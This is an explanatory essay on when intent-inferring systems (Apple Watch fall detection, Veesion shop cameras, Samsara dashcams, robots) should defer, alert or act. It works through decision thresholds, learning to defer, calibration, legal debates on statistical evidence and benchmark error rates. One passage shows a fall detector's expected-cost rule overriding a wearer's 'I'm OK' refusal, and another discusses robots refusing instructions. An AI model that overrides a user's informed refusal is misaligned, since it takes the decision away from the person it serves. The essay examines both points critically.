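# Should AI systems that watch people act on uncertain readings of their intent?

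## What these systems infer and what they can do about it

Many cameras, wearable sensors and assistive devices now run action recognition software, which labels what a person is physically doing from video or sensor data. Some of this software also performs intent inference, which estimates the purpose behind an action or the action a person is about to take. Both produce guesses, and a guess about purpose can be wrong even when the camera has captured every movement. Whoever builds or buys such a system therefore has to decide in advance whether it should respond to a guess by waiting, calling a human or acting on its own.

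The watched person is the one whose behaviour the system reads. They may also be its user. The operator is the human who receives the system's alerts and decides what to do.

### Three ordinary examples

Fall Detection is an assistive feature of the Apple Watch, which many people already wear. Apple says that after a hard fall, the watch taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows a message with an "I'm OK" button and a way to call for help. If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for a response. If the wearer has been still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with a sound that grows louder, then calls the emergency services, plays them a recorded message and gives them the wearer's location. Apple warns that the watch cannot detect every fall and may mistake high-impact activity for a fall.

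In shops, the French company Veesion sells software that plugs into existing security cameras. One of its account executives told TechCentral, a South African technology news site, in 2024 that the model works in three layers: one finds people, one finds products on the shelf, and one looks for gestures and picks out those it classes as suspicious. Staff then receive a clip of 8 to 20 seconds. Veesion has equipped 2,000 to 3,000 stores in France, according to Farrant (2026), in *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters*. What follows an alert is usually undramatic. Midy (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi n° 1142*, a report to the French National Assembly, describes a shopkeeper who looks at the screen, notices an object going into a pocket, and simply makes sure that the customer goes through the till. (Midy was arguing for a bill to legalise such cameras, so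 his picture may be a kind one.)

The workplace example is a dashboard camera with a driver-facing lens, which Samsara sells to companies that run vehicle fleets. At the default settings, nine seconds of apparent inattention at more than 25 mph produces an event. If the event also meets some minimum criteria, a five-second clip goes to an inbox for the fleet's managers, and the event affects the driver's safety score. Samsara's examples of inattention include eating, texting and looking down to adjust the radio. The company acknowledges false positives, and its advice for reducing them is mostly that drivers take off sunglasses and hats and keep their hands away from their faces.

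### From pixels to purpose

Suppose a customer in a shop lowers her right arm and her hand goes into her coat pocket. A system that labels this "theft" has to infer it in stages.

The system starts with pixels, a grid of numbers for colour and brightness that the camera updates many times a second. Nothing in the grid labels a person or a pocket. Using these numbers already assumes that the camera had a usable view, but a shelf may have hidden the person's hand, or poor light may have blurred it.

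The software then detects objects and body pose. It draws boxes around the person and the products near her, and places keypoints on her shoulders, elbows and wrists. *MINT-RVAE* (2025) concerns robots that predict whether a person intends to interact with them. Its pose model outputs two coordinates and a confidence score for each keypoint, so a body with M keypoints becomes a list of 3M numbers per frame. The intent model receives those numbers and a set of facial emotion scores, but not the image. In the shop, the wrist disappears from view at about the moment that matters, so its position becomes an estimate. If the hand is holding something, identifying it as a packet from the shelf and not a phone is also an assumption.

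The system then assigns an action label to a sequence of poses, such as "puts item in pocket". That label assumes that the person was holding an item, that they were putting it in the pocket rather than taking something out, and that one of the system's available labels fits what happened. Someone warming an empty hand in a pocket can make nearly the same movement as someone pocketing a lipstick.

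The last stage is inferring purpose. The customer may be putting away her own phone or feeling for a shopping list. She may have no basket and be carrying a lipstick to the till in her pocket, or she may be stealing it. The path of her arm can be identical in the last two cases, which differ in whether she later pays.

Phu, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, make the same distinction between actions, which a camera can observe directly, and intents, which software has to infer from sequences of actions. They add that the meaning of an action often becomes clear only in later frames. Until then, context can help. In their example, "looking at a phone" becomes "checking map directions" once the system has established that the person is trying to get somewhere. *Investigating the ability to read others’ intentions using humanoid robots* gives the example of someone reaching for a drawer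 with a closed bottle of wine on the table, who is more likely to want a bottle opener than a fork. But using context this way assumes that the person is doing what people usually do in such a scene.

There is disagreement about how much a movement reveals about its purpose. Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018), in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, give the example of someone raising a hand in the street, who could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. In their view, slight variations in a movement carry some information about its purpose. That would help a system choose between a few known purposes under good viewing conditions. It is less clear that it would help a ceiling camera judge why someone's hand is moving to a coat pocket.

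*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026), which aims to help robots understand the people around them, explicitly assumes that the observed person is not deceptive or pursuing unattainable goals. This is reasonable for a kitchen robot. But a shoplifter tries to look like a customer, so the assumption fails in the cases a security camera is meant to catch.

Each stage depends on the one before, so the uncertainties multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pose is right 95% of the time, the action label is right 90% of the time when the pose is right, and the purpose is right 70% of the time when the action label is right. All three are then right about 60% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70). The final answer can be right a little more often than that, because the system will sometimes reach the right purpose by luck after an earlier mistake. Some models go from video to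 label in one pass, with no separate pose stage, but they still depend on the same assumptions, which are harder to inspect.

The watch also makes a chain of inferences, from motion readings to an impact, from the impact to a fall, and from the fall to a person who needs help. It can check the last inference by asking the wearer. The dashboard camera cannot measure attention, so the product infers attention from the position of the driver's head. According to another version of Samsara's guidance, an event can trigger when the head is outside its normal range, off and on, for a sustained period.

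### Fixed lists and open questions

Detectors also differ in where their labels come from. Many use a fixed list of events. The list in Veesion's *What gestures are detected by an intelligent shoplifting prevention solution?* (2025) includes products hidden under clothing, products added in or under a pushchair, a product held close to the body "without any certainty of concealment", and a category for ambiguous gestures. The French rules for camera analysis around the 2024 Olympics were stricter. They allowed only eight events, all of which a bystander could identify without guessing at anyone's intent. Midy lists them as abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the flow of traffic, presence in a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd surge, overcrowding and the start of a fire.

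A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text, so its owner can describe the event to look for in ordinary words. The system in *MoG-VLM* (2026) first writes captions for video frames, and a language model then marks each caption as normal or anomalous according to written instructions. Those instructions include "inappropriate running" and "fleeing", which both already contain a judgement about purpose. Such models can also decide when to respond. The model in *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) watches a live feed and each second stays silent, speaks, or passes a hard problem to another model in the background. This flexibility makes testing harder. A tester can measure the error rates of a detector with eight events for each event, but when a model accepts any question, each new wording is in effect a new detector whose error rates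 are unknown until someone measures them.

### Defer, alert or act

Once a system has a guess about a person's intent, it can defer, alert or act. Deferring means waiting for more evidence or asking the person being watched. Alerting means notifying an operator, who decides what to do. Acting means changing something in the world without a human deciding first, such as stopping a car, moving a robot arm or docking pay. The machine-learning literature on "learning to defer" uses "defer" to mean handing the case to a human expert, which here would count as alerting.

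The watch defers by prompting the wearer and waiting for an answer. If none comes, it acts by placing the call, with no operator in between. Veesion's software only alerts. Samsara's camera both alerts and acts on the same event. It sends a clip to the managers' inbox, which is an alert, and affects the driver's score, which is an act, though it is easy to overlook because nothing visibly moves.

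Deferring is the easiest of the three to reverse, since the system can still alert or act a moment later. But it takes time, and the delay falls on whoever the event harms. A shop owner may lose a lipstick, while a person who has fallen waits longer for help, and with some injuries a lost minute can't be made up.

An alert is reversible as long as the operator checks it before acting, and a false one then takes up some of the operator's attention. If the operator acts without checking, a guard may follow the watched person around the shop or accuse them in front of other customers, and an apology does not entirely undo that.

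Acting is the hardest option to reverse, because the error affects the watched person or a bystander before anyone has reviewed it. Some errors are easier to correct than others. If an Apple Watch calls emergency services by mistake, Apple tells the wearer to stay on the line until a responder answers and then explain, which takes a few minutes of two people's time. An employer can pay back wages docked in error, provided that the worker notices and somebody listens. If a robot arm knocks hot tea into someone's lap, nobody can undo the spill.

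It also matters whether the people affected by a system's errors chose the system. A watch wearer who is tired of false alarms can turn the feature off, but shoppers and drivers live with the false alarms of a system that someone else bought and adjusted.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an event that did not happen. A miss, or false negative, is an event that the system did not report. The detection rate is the share of real events that the system reports, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that the system reports as events.

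Neither rate answers the question an operator has when the phone buzzes, which is how likely this alert is to be correct. The share of alerts that are correct is the system's precision. It depends on the base rate: how common the event is among all the situations the system examines. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Correct alerts then make up a share bd of all situations, false alarms make up (1 − b)f, and

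$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

In a shop with 10,000 customer visits, 10 of which involve a theft, a detector that catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of honest visits would produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990). Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%. Yet it would classify about 99% of visits correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, even though a detector that never issued an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

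Catching every thief would raise precision only to about 9%. To make half the alerts correct, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. Moving the detector to a site where one visit in ten involved a theft would raise precision more than either change, to 91%, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. Precision measured at one site is therefore a poor guide to precision at another where the event being detected is rarer.

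The base rate also depends on what counts as one situation. A camera that checks a new ten-second window throughout a twelve-hour day makes 4,320 judgements. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, it would raise about 43 false alarms a day even if every customer were honest.

Most detectors attach a confidence to each output. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 200 alerts a confidence of 80%, about 160 of them are correct. Calibration can fail when a system is moved to a new setting. One that was well calibrated in a shop with frequent theft will tend to be overconfident in a shop where theft is rare. A confidence also applies only to the output it is attached to. The pose model in *MINT-RVAE* attaches a confidence to its estimate of where a wrist is, and a value of 0.97 is no evidence about why the hand moved.

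The threshold is the confidence above which the system alerts or acts. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Some products use a quantity other than confidence. Samsara customers, for example, can choose whether 7, 9 or 13 seconds of apparent inattention counts as an event. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the detector separates events from non-events perfectly, so the choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

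## When acting on a probability is justified

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a simple way to set a threshold for acting. The designer estimates how bad each kind of error would be, weights that loss by the error's probability, and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but people disagree about which losses to count and whether a lower expected loss is enough to justify doing something to a person who may be innocent or may not want help.

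### The expected-cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an event is real, and suppose for now that the system can only act or do nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_false. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, and that mistake costs C_miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

Rearranging gives the rule: act if

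$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, so both can be measured in money, minutes or an arbitrary scale. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the system should often act even though the event probably hasn't happened. Similarly, people leave a building when the fire alarm rings, though most of them expect no fire.

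Each cost is a difference between two outcomes. C_miss is how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when the event is real. If a neighbour is already calling the emergency services, C_miss is small no matter how bad the fall was.

### Adding a question

Many systems can also ask the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyzes the value of asking, using a Microsoft program called LookOut that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

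In Horvitz's analysis, each combination of response and true goal has a value between zero and one. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, the expected values of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines that cross at the threshold derived above. Asking adds a third line. If the user doesn't want the service, a question annoys them less than an unwanted calendar would, and if they do want it, a question is slightly worse than getting it right away. As the probability rises, the best response therefore changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

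These thresholds depend on circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more annoying, so LookOut should require more confidence before opening one. It should require less if the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse.

Suppose a watch has detected a possible fall. On an arbitrary scale, missing an emergency does 100 units of harm, sending a needless ambulance does 10 and asking the wearer a question does 1. Assume for now that the wearer always answers correctly, and that silence means they need help.

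| Response | Cost if the fall is real | Cost if there was no fall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |

Ignoring the event has a lower expected loss than asking when 100p is less than 1, that is, when p is below 1%. Asking has a lower expected loss than acting when 1 is less than 10(1 − p), that is, when p is below 90%. So the watch should ignore the event below 1%, ask from 1% to 90%, and send an ambulance above 90%. If it couldn't ask, it should send an ambulance at anything above 9.1% (10/110). Asking is worthwhile because the loss from it is only 1. If that loss were above about 9.1, the watch should never ask, since either ignoring or acting would have a lower expected loss at every probability.

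Asking also takes time. If the delay adds a loss of 5 when the fall is real, the expected loss from asking becomes 1 + 5p. This is lower than 10(1 − p) only when p is below 60%, so the upper limit drops from 90% to 60%. The lower limit hardly moves, because real falls are rare at such low probabilities and the delay seldom matters.

Wrong answers also lower the upper limit. Someone who has hit their head may press "I'm OK" out of confusion or embarrassment. If 5% of the people who need help did so, they would add another 5p to the expected loss from asking (5% of 100), and the limit would fall further, to 45%. All these figures are invented, but in general, the slower or less reliable the answer, the lower the probability at which the system should act without asking.

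Chow's rule, an older result from pattern recognition, has a similar structure. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best balance between errors and rejections for a system that may decline to label an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out the loss-based version, in which the system abstains when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds a fixed loss from rejection. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. The watch's original 90% limit is Chow's rule with c = 0.1, because a needless ambulance is ten times as bad as a question.

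The method extends to the many systems that can be wrong in more than two ways. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies it to robots that receive plain-language instructions. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. Derner assigns a penalty to each of the twelve combinations, from 0 for the correct response to 20 for executing an unsafe instruction. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, more than asking about a clear one, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to execute it. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is impossible, the robot should execute it when it is more than 67% confident that the instruction is clear, but if the only doubt is whether it is unsafe, the threshold rises to 95%. A single threshold would make the robot too cautious about instructions that might be impossible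 or too reckless about those that might be unsafe.

Derner tested the method on written descriptions of scenes and instructions. The method executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler designs. One of those designs stated the costs in the language model's prompt, an approach that earlier studies cited by Derner had also found unreliable. In settings for which Derner had not fitted the system, its cost was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, but never significantly higher.

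### Handing the case to a person

Alerting an operator resembles asking a question, except that the operator can be wrong too. Research on learning to defer to a human expert accounts for this. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor because its confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide anyway. It should also hand over some cases where its confidence is fairly high, if they involve illnesses the doctor knows well.

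Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the exact condition when every error costs the same. Write x for what the model can observe, Y for the correct answer and M for the expert's answer. The model should hand over the case when

$$\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid x) \;\le\; \Pr(M=Y \mid x)$$

Under this rule, the model hands a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right about it as the model's best guess. Chow's rule is the special case in which every handover carries the same penalty.

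The model and the rule for handing cases to an expert also have to suit each other. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that has to classify two groups of cases, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. If a developer trains the model alone, it compromises between the groups and may do badly on both. Training it together with the handover rule lets it specialise in the group where the expert needs help.

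Madras and colleagues tested the idea on data about criminal reoffending and patients' health. They simulated the human with a second classifier that had extra information, and in one test they made it unreliable by flipping 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients. The model learned to pass on fewer cases from the group where the simulated human was unreliable and more from the other group. The best combinations of the two were more accurate than either the simulated human or an ordinary classifier alone. This shows that the method can find a stable weakness, but a real operator gets tired, changes shift and reacts to the alerts themselves. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the case where the available experts change.

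Few systems estimate how uncertain they are about the human. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* and found that only 10 modelled this uncertainty, mostly in coarse ways.

Applying the equal-cost version to watched people is also risky. Suppose a model is 70% sure a customer is stealing, and an operator looking at a blurred clip would be right 60% of the time. The inequality then favours leaving the decision to the model, but it treats wrongly accusing someone and missing a thief as equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation can weight the two errors differently, which a shop would need. Even then, the model and the operator may both be too inaccurate to justify an accusation, and waiting may be the right response.

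### When the confidence is wrong

Every rule described so far takes the probability as given, so a miscalibrated system can follow the rule perfectly and still choose badly. Suppose the watch, with no cost for delay, reports 95% confidence in 1,000 possible falls, but only half are real. It acts every time and sends 500 needless ambulances, at a cost of 5,000, when asking would have cost 1,000. Underconfidence can do just as much harm. If the watch gives another 1,000 events a probability of 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, it ignores them all and misses 50 falls, which again costs 5,000 instead of 1,000.

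Learning to defer has the same weakness in two places, because it compares two probabilities and either can be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that overconfident models make mistakes on hard cases without flagging them, while underconfident models send easy cases to the more expensive reviewer unnecessarily.

Extreme thresholds are especially hard to check. If the watch is perfectly calibrated, 100 events that it gives a 1% probability will include about one real fall on average, but more than a third of such samples will include none. A tester needs many more cases to tell 1% from 0.5%, and that difference determines whether the watch asks or stays silent.

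Developers often choose a threshold by finding the point at which a model seems accurate enough on a labelled sample. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this with models that choose among options described in text. The resulting thresholds failed to reliably reach the target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. One reason is that a threshold can look good on one sample partly by luck and then do worse on the next. A method called Learn then Test, which adds a statistical margin, reliably reached the target in all 190. On newly collected items, however, methods with such margins missed it in two of six cases. A threshold that Brom set on English text for 95% accuracy reached that level in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Brom's tests did not involve video, but a threshold can look good by luck on any type of input.

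A confidence estimate can also be too coarse to use. Derner tried estimating confidence from the agreement among ten answers to the same question, but the answers were often unanimous, and calibration gave every unanimous vote the same probability. For two of six model configurations, that probability was below the threshold for acting, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. Derner's full system avoided this by adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

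### Whose costs count

Horvitz counted value "for the user", which made sense for LookOut because the program interrupted the same person whose email it read, and that person could adjust the thresholds or run the program only by hand. A watch wearer is in nearly the same position, although an ambulance sent needlessly is unavailable to anyone else who needs it.

A retailer sets the costs used to decide when a guard should approach a customer, but the customer bears some of them. Suppose a theft costs the shop 20 and a guard's wasted trip across the floor costs it 1. The guard should then approach at any probability of theft above about 5% (1/21). If a wrongful confrontation also costs the customer 59, the total cost of a false alarm is 60 and the threshold rises to 75% (60/80), even though the software and the video are the same. Derner acknowledges that the numbers in such a table reflect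 a preference and are not estimates, so it matters whose preference they reflect.

A retailer can reasonably reply that honest customers pay for theft through higher prices, and that a polite question does much less harm than 59 on this scale. Both points should be included in the calculation. The argument that customers can shop elsewhere is weaker where most shops use similar cameras, and it does little to help an employee who would have to leave a job to avoid them.

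Adding up everyone's gains and losses can favour a policy that helps many people a little and badly harms a few honest people, perhaps the same few each time. Someone who defends deciding by expected gains and losses can respond by giving more weight to humiliation and repeated errors. A critic will say that some ways of treating an innocent person are wrong whatever the total.

### Evidence about other people

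Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a high probability is enough to hold someone responsible. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that a weaving taxi forces a woman off the road. She cannot see its colour, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to the Red Cab company. The probability that Red Cab is responsible is therefore 60%, and a civil claim needs only more than 50%. Yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

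The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In Thomson's second case, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other 5. A single pellet kills him. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95%, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong.

Thomson thinks such evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. If the cab looked red to a witness, its being red would explain why it looked that way. The share of red cabs in town has no such connection with the accident, so a jury that relied on it might reach the right verdict, but only by luck. Thomson accepts statistics that do have this connection. In a discrimination case, statistics on an employer's workforce can count as individual evidence, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the refusal to hire the plaintiff.

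In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time with records showing that one company owns 70% of the buses. They apply a test called Sensitivity, which is whether the court would still have found against the company if the bus had belonged to someone else. A court relying on the eyewitness probably would not have, but a court relying on the ownership records would have, because the records would have been the same.

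But they do not think courts should value this for its own sake. They ask which legal system a parent would choose for their children: one with philosophically better evidence, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they say, would be a kind of fetishism. In their view, the law has reason to care because of incentives. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people in a stadium came in without a ticket. If a court will convict anyone present on that percentage alone, buying a ticket gives a person no legal protection.

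The dispute is still open. Michael Pardo has argued that the law should instead look for Safety (roughly, that the finding could not easily have been wrong), and Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply to him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Courts also differ. Enoch and Fisher note in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts often exclude statistical evidence even when it is as strong as individual evidence. But in 1980 a Michigan appeals court found the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

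A camera that infers intent produces a mixture of the two kinds of evidence. Its evidence about the customer's action resembles the eyewitness's, because the software would probably not have reported a hand in a pocket if her hand had stayed on her trolley. Its evidence about her purpose is sensitive to the theft only if she would have left the lipstick on the shelf if she had not meant to steal it. If she would instead have carried it to the till in the same pocket, the alert would have come anyway, and the inference that she is a thief rests on how often other people who make that gesture fail to pay.

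Calibration makes this problem more visible because a calibrated probability has to reflect the base rate. The shop detector in the earlier example had a precision of 8% in one shop and 91% in another where theft was more common. The same woman making the same gesture could therefore fall below a 50% threshold in the first shop and above it in the second, only because other customers steal more there. On Thomson's view, other customers' thefts are a poor reason to accuse her. Enoch and colleagues' argument applies most clearly if guards stop people for their age or clothing, since an honest customer then gets stopped whatever she does with the goods.

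Defenders of statistical evidence reply that eyewitnesses are fallible too, and that discarding accurate evidence leads to more mistakes, each of which harms somebody. Thomson accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic. She thinks individual evidence adds something other than a higher probability, but concedes that it is very hard to explain why such evidence makes us less reluctant to hold someone liable.

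How much this matters depends on what the system does next. Enoch and colleagues allow that statistics can make it rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, and that some precautions against harm may raise no suspicion at all. Putting an extra employee beside a shelf where theft is common accuses nobody, but detaining a customer because she stood there is much closer to convicting the man in the stadium.

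### Purposes that nobody has carried out

Intent inference raises a further difficulty because the event it predicts may not have happened yet. In Thomson's shooting case, both men had fired, so the law could punish each of them for attempted murder. But a customer who has put a lipstick in her pocket and not yet passed the till can still change her mind, even if she meant to steal it. Penalizing her at this point would punish her before she has made a final choice.

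Intervening early hides the system's mistakes. If a guard removes a suspected shoplifter from the shop, nobody finds out whether she would have paid. The shop may record a prevented theft, and a developer who uses that record to calibrate the system will treat the system's guess as a fact.

Prevention has to come before the event, so the objection to acting on a probability applies mainly to penalties, such as docking pay or banning someone from a shop. A car that brakes for a pedestrian cannot wait for the collision to confirm that the driver had not seen them, and nobody thinks of the braking as a punishment. The shopkeeper in Midy's report prevents the theft by steering the customer to the till, without deciding what she intended. If the customer was going to pay anyway, she loses very little.

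Some kinds of prevention do take something away from people, however. If a car won't start because it has wrongly classed the driver as drunk, the driver is stranded, whether or not anyone calls it a penalty. Any impaired-driving mandate has to deal with this risk.

### When holding back does the harm

These objections are about people whom a system harms by acting. A system can also harm people by failing to act, and those who demand certainty ignore that harm. In the expected-cost formula, if a false alarm has a finite cost, the threshold reaches 100% only when C_miss is zero. Requiring a fall detector to be certain before it acts therefore means treating a missed fall as harmless.

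If 100 watch wearers have not answered the prompt and each has a 95% probability of needing help, waiting for certainty would prevent about 5 needless ambulance trips but leave about 95 people on the floor. On the scale used earlier, waiting would avoid 50 units of harm and allow 9,500.

Thomson's essay is sceptical about convicting people on probabilities, but it offers some support for acting on them here. She distinguishes the mistake-loss, which is what someone loses by relying on a false claim, from the omission-loss, which is what they lose by failing to rely on a true one. The more the mistake-loss exceeds the omission-loss, the surer a speaker must be before vouching for the claim. Criminal courts require a high degree of certainty because society regards convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. With a possible fall, the omission-loss is larger. Thomson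 is writing about juries and claims to knowledge, not rescue, but her reasoning does not support requiring courtroom proof before sending an ambulance.

The supplier of a fall detector arguably has a stronger duty to respond than a passer-by does. A daughter who trusts the device may stop phoning her father every evening. If he then falls and the device does not respond because the reading is uncertain, he may be worse off than if she had never bought it. People may also prefer a system that tries, as in a user study cited by Derner, where people preferred a robot that attempted something to one that refused.

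The case for acting is open to abuse, though, because C_miss is easy to inflate. If a vendor rates a missed attack as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula puts the threshold for acting at a probability of about 0.01%. At that threshold, about 10,000 responses would be false for every real attack. They would frighten people and tie up responders, and some might injure somebody. An estimate of C_false based on a single isolated mistake would then be much too low. Taking emergencies seriously requires a careful count of false alarms, because responders who are out on a false call cannot attend a real one.

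### Help that nobody asked for

Even a correct reading does not show that a person wants help. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and a system that sends unrequested help can do this without any factual error. A woman who has slipped off a chair may prefer to get up slowly by herself. If an ambulance arrives anyway, the neighbours see it, and her family may start discussing whether she can go on living alone. A penalty of 10 for a "needless ambulance" may not account for any of this.

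A bigger problem arises if the system treats her answer only as evidence. Suppose the watch puts the probability that she needs help at 80%, and she presses "I'm OK". Suppose also, as before, that 5% of people who need help press that button, along with everyone who doesn't. The probability then falls to about 17% (0.04/0.24), which is still above 9.1%, the threshold for acting when there is no further question to ask. Under the expected-cost rule, the system would therefore send an ambulance after she had refused one.

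Someone worried about paternalism will object that the calculation treats her answer only as evidence about her condition, when it is also a decision about her own body and home, which she is normally entitled to make even if she is wrong. A designer could try to account for this by adding a large penalty for overriding a refusal. That would change the result in this example, but a high enough probability could still outweigh her decision.

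The best reply is that some people are in no position to decide. An unconscious person has not refused anything, and someone with a head injury may press a button without understanding the question. A system should therefore treat silence differently from refusal. Horvitz designed LookOut, which offers to schedule meetings, to withdraw politely if the user ignored it, since that user is probably busy, but someone who ignores a watch's fall alarm may be unable to move. If the wearer does not respond, the watch can reasonably do what she agreed to when she turned the feature on, provided that she turned it on herself, rather than a relative or care home. If she clearly refuses, it should normally stop. If there is a specific reason to doubt that she understood, it can alert someone who will talk to her before anyone sends an ambulance.

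## How often models misread actions and intentions

How well any threshold for acting works depends on how often the system's readings are right. Researchers usually measure this by testing models on recorded video that people have labelled, and scores vary widely with the task. Choosing among five explanations for a finished clip is much easier than predicting what a person will do next, so a high score on the first task is weak evidence that a model can do the second.

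### Who did what

Models tested in late 2026 still made mistakes about what people were doing, before having to infer why. *ActionLens* (2026) tested 20 vision-language models on 6,701 multiple-choice questions about video. The models scored about 70% on questions about how one action gave way to the next, but as low as 34% on questions about which of several people had done something. There, most models tended to pick an action that someone else in the scene was performing. Some of these errors came from the question format, because the models did poorly when questions identified people by number. Most models were also close to chance at judging where someone was looking, which people got right 89.6% of the time.

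If two customers stand at the same shelf and one pockets a lipstick, a system that confuses who did what may detect the theft but attribute it to the wrong customer. A test that measures only whether the system detects thefts would count that as a success.

Models also struggle with short movements. *EgoActionBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and systems, including commercial ones, on 1,407 clips from cameras that people wore during ordinary tasks. The models had to list what each hand did and when, and half of the actions lasted 0.6 seconds or less. They missed short actions, ran separate actions together and assigned actions to the wrong hand. Training two small open models on examples with this level of detail raised their scores by 15.9 and 23.2 points, so some of the weakness is probably due to a lack of suitable training data.

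### Explaining a finished clip

*IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known set of test questions about intent. Its clips show everyday social life, and its questions are about actions that can have different purposes in different settings. Pointing at a cup during a meal may mean that someone wants water, but beside a sink full of dirty cups it may mean that the cup needs washing. The test portion has 2,134 questions with five possible answers each, so random guessing would score 20%.

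On a test that asks why people in videos do things, with five answers to choose from, people scored 78.5%. Li and colleagues' best system scored 64.8%. It gave GPT-4 a description of the video and another model's scores for the five answers. But GPT-4 scored 54.6% when given only the questions and answers. Many of the questions can therefore be answered with common sense about why people usually do things, and a camera that relied on it would tend to report the usual reason whatever the person was doing.

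To see how much the models depended on easy wrong answers, Li and colleagues built contrast sets, replacing one wrong answer with a copy of the correct answer that had one part changed. For example, when the correct answer was that a woman walked back "to push stroller", the new option was "to drive stroller". When the altered verb was close in meaning to the original, the GPT-4 system's score dropped from 64.8% to 59.7%, while people's dropped from 78.5% to 76.2%.

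The models' larger drop suggests a weaker grasp of the scene, but some of the new options are hard to call wrong. In one clip, a girl puts her hands on the floor before standing up. The correct answer is "support herself", and a model was marked wrong for choosing "balance herself". Part of the drop may therefore come from differences in word choice.

Rahimi and colleagues report that their system, IntentVLM, matches human performance on IntentQA. It scored 85.2% on the test questions and 79.9% on a separate validation set. The claim is accurate for this test but narrow. The developers trained the system on IntentQA's roughly 12,000 training questions, which gave it plenty of practice in how these annotators describe motives. The annotators' shared view also determines which answers count as correct, since the dataset contains viewers' interpretations, not the filmed people's own accounts.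 A system that beats people on such a test is better at predicting what the annotators agreed on, but the annotators could all have misread the person.

The five options matter even more. When Rahimi and colleagues removed them and asked for an answer in free text, the system scored about 19 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answer. An untrained model of similar size did about as well. Word overlap is a crude measure, and this result does not show how often the free-text answers were wrong. For example, "phoning a friend" and "making a call" share only the word "a". Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the options narrow the problem and let a model exploit shortcuts. A system interpreting a gesture on a shop camera would not have five explanations to choose from, with one guaranteed to be true.

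### Predicting the next action

A robot that helps in a kitchen has to respond before a person finishes an action, and often before they start it. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation...*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicts such actions. They showed the model first-person kitchen video that stopped just before an action and asked for the ten most likely next actions. Its first guess was right about 16% of the time on the EGTEA Gaze+ dataset and about 3% of the time on the larger EPIC-KITCHENS-100. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, the full list of ten contained the right action in only about 12% of cases.

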